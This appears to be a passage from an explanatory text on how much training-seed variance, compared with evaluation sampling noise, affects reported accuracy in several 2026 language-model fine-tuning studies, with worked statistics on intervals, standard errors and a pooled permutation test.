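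The size of training variance relative to evaluation noise differs greatly between recipes. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with three seeds and got 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the MATH-500 test. The standard deviation is 24 points, and the 95% $t$ interval for the recipe's average accuracy covers 0% to 100%. The study estimates that training seeds matter roughly fifty times as much as the random sampling of answers from one trained model. By contrast, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, near the low end of the 0.2 to 1.2 points it found when re-evaluating fixed models.

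*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) falls in between. Its chrF++ scores, which measure how closely generated text matches a reference, had standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points between seeds. The bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of only 0.43 to 0.51. Retraining therefore contributes more variance than the choice of test items, perhaps three times as much. The paper describes the two as the same size because it compares the standard deviation between seeds with the full width of the interval.

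Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more training sets to try to raise accuracy before they varied the seed of their Greek-language runs. The gap between their best and worst seeds was 7.7 points, larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting. They also compared a method for selecting good training examples with a random selection of the same size. The method scored 69.5% and the random selection 69.0%, with one run of each, so the method may well help or hurt accuracy modestly.

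Some comparisons in their study did not need more runs. The same three seeds produced reasoning with median lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with 1,010 for the original model, a difference too large for any plausible seed effect to explain.

One accuracy difference was also statistically significant, and it came from pooling runs with different recipes. Across 15 separately trained networks, a second phase of training on direct answers lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. If the networks were split about evenly and the standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points, a gap of 6.9 would be about three standard errors. The other differences between the recipes could still have influenced the result, since they were not assigned at random. A planned version of this design, in which every run helps test several changes at once, would provide enough runs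 with less compute than repeating each recipe 11 times.
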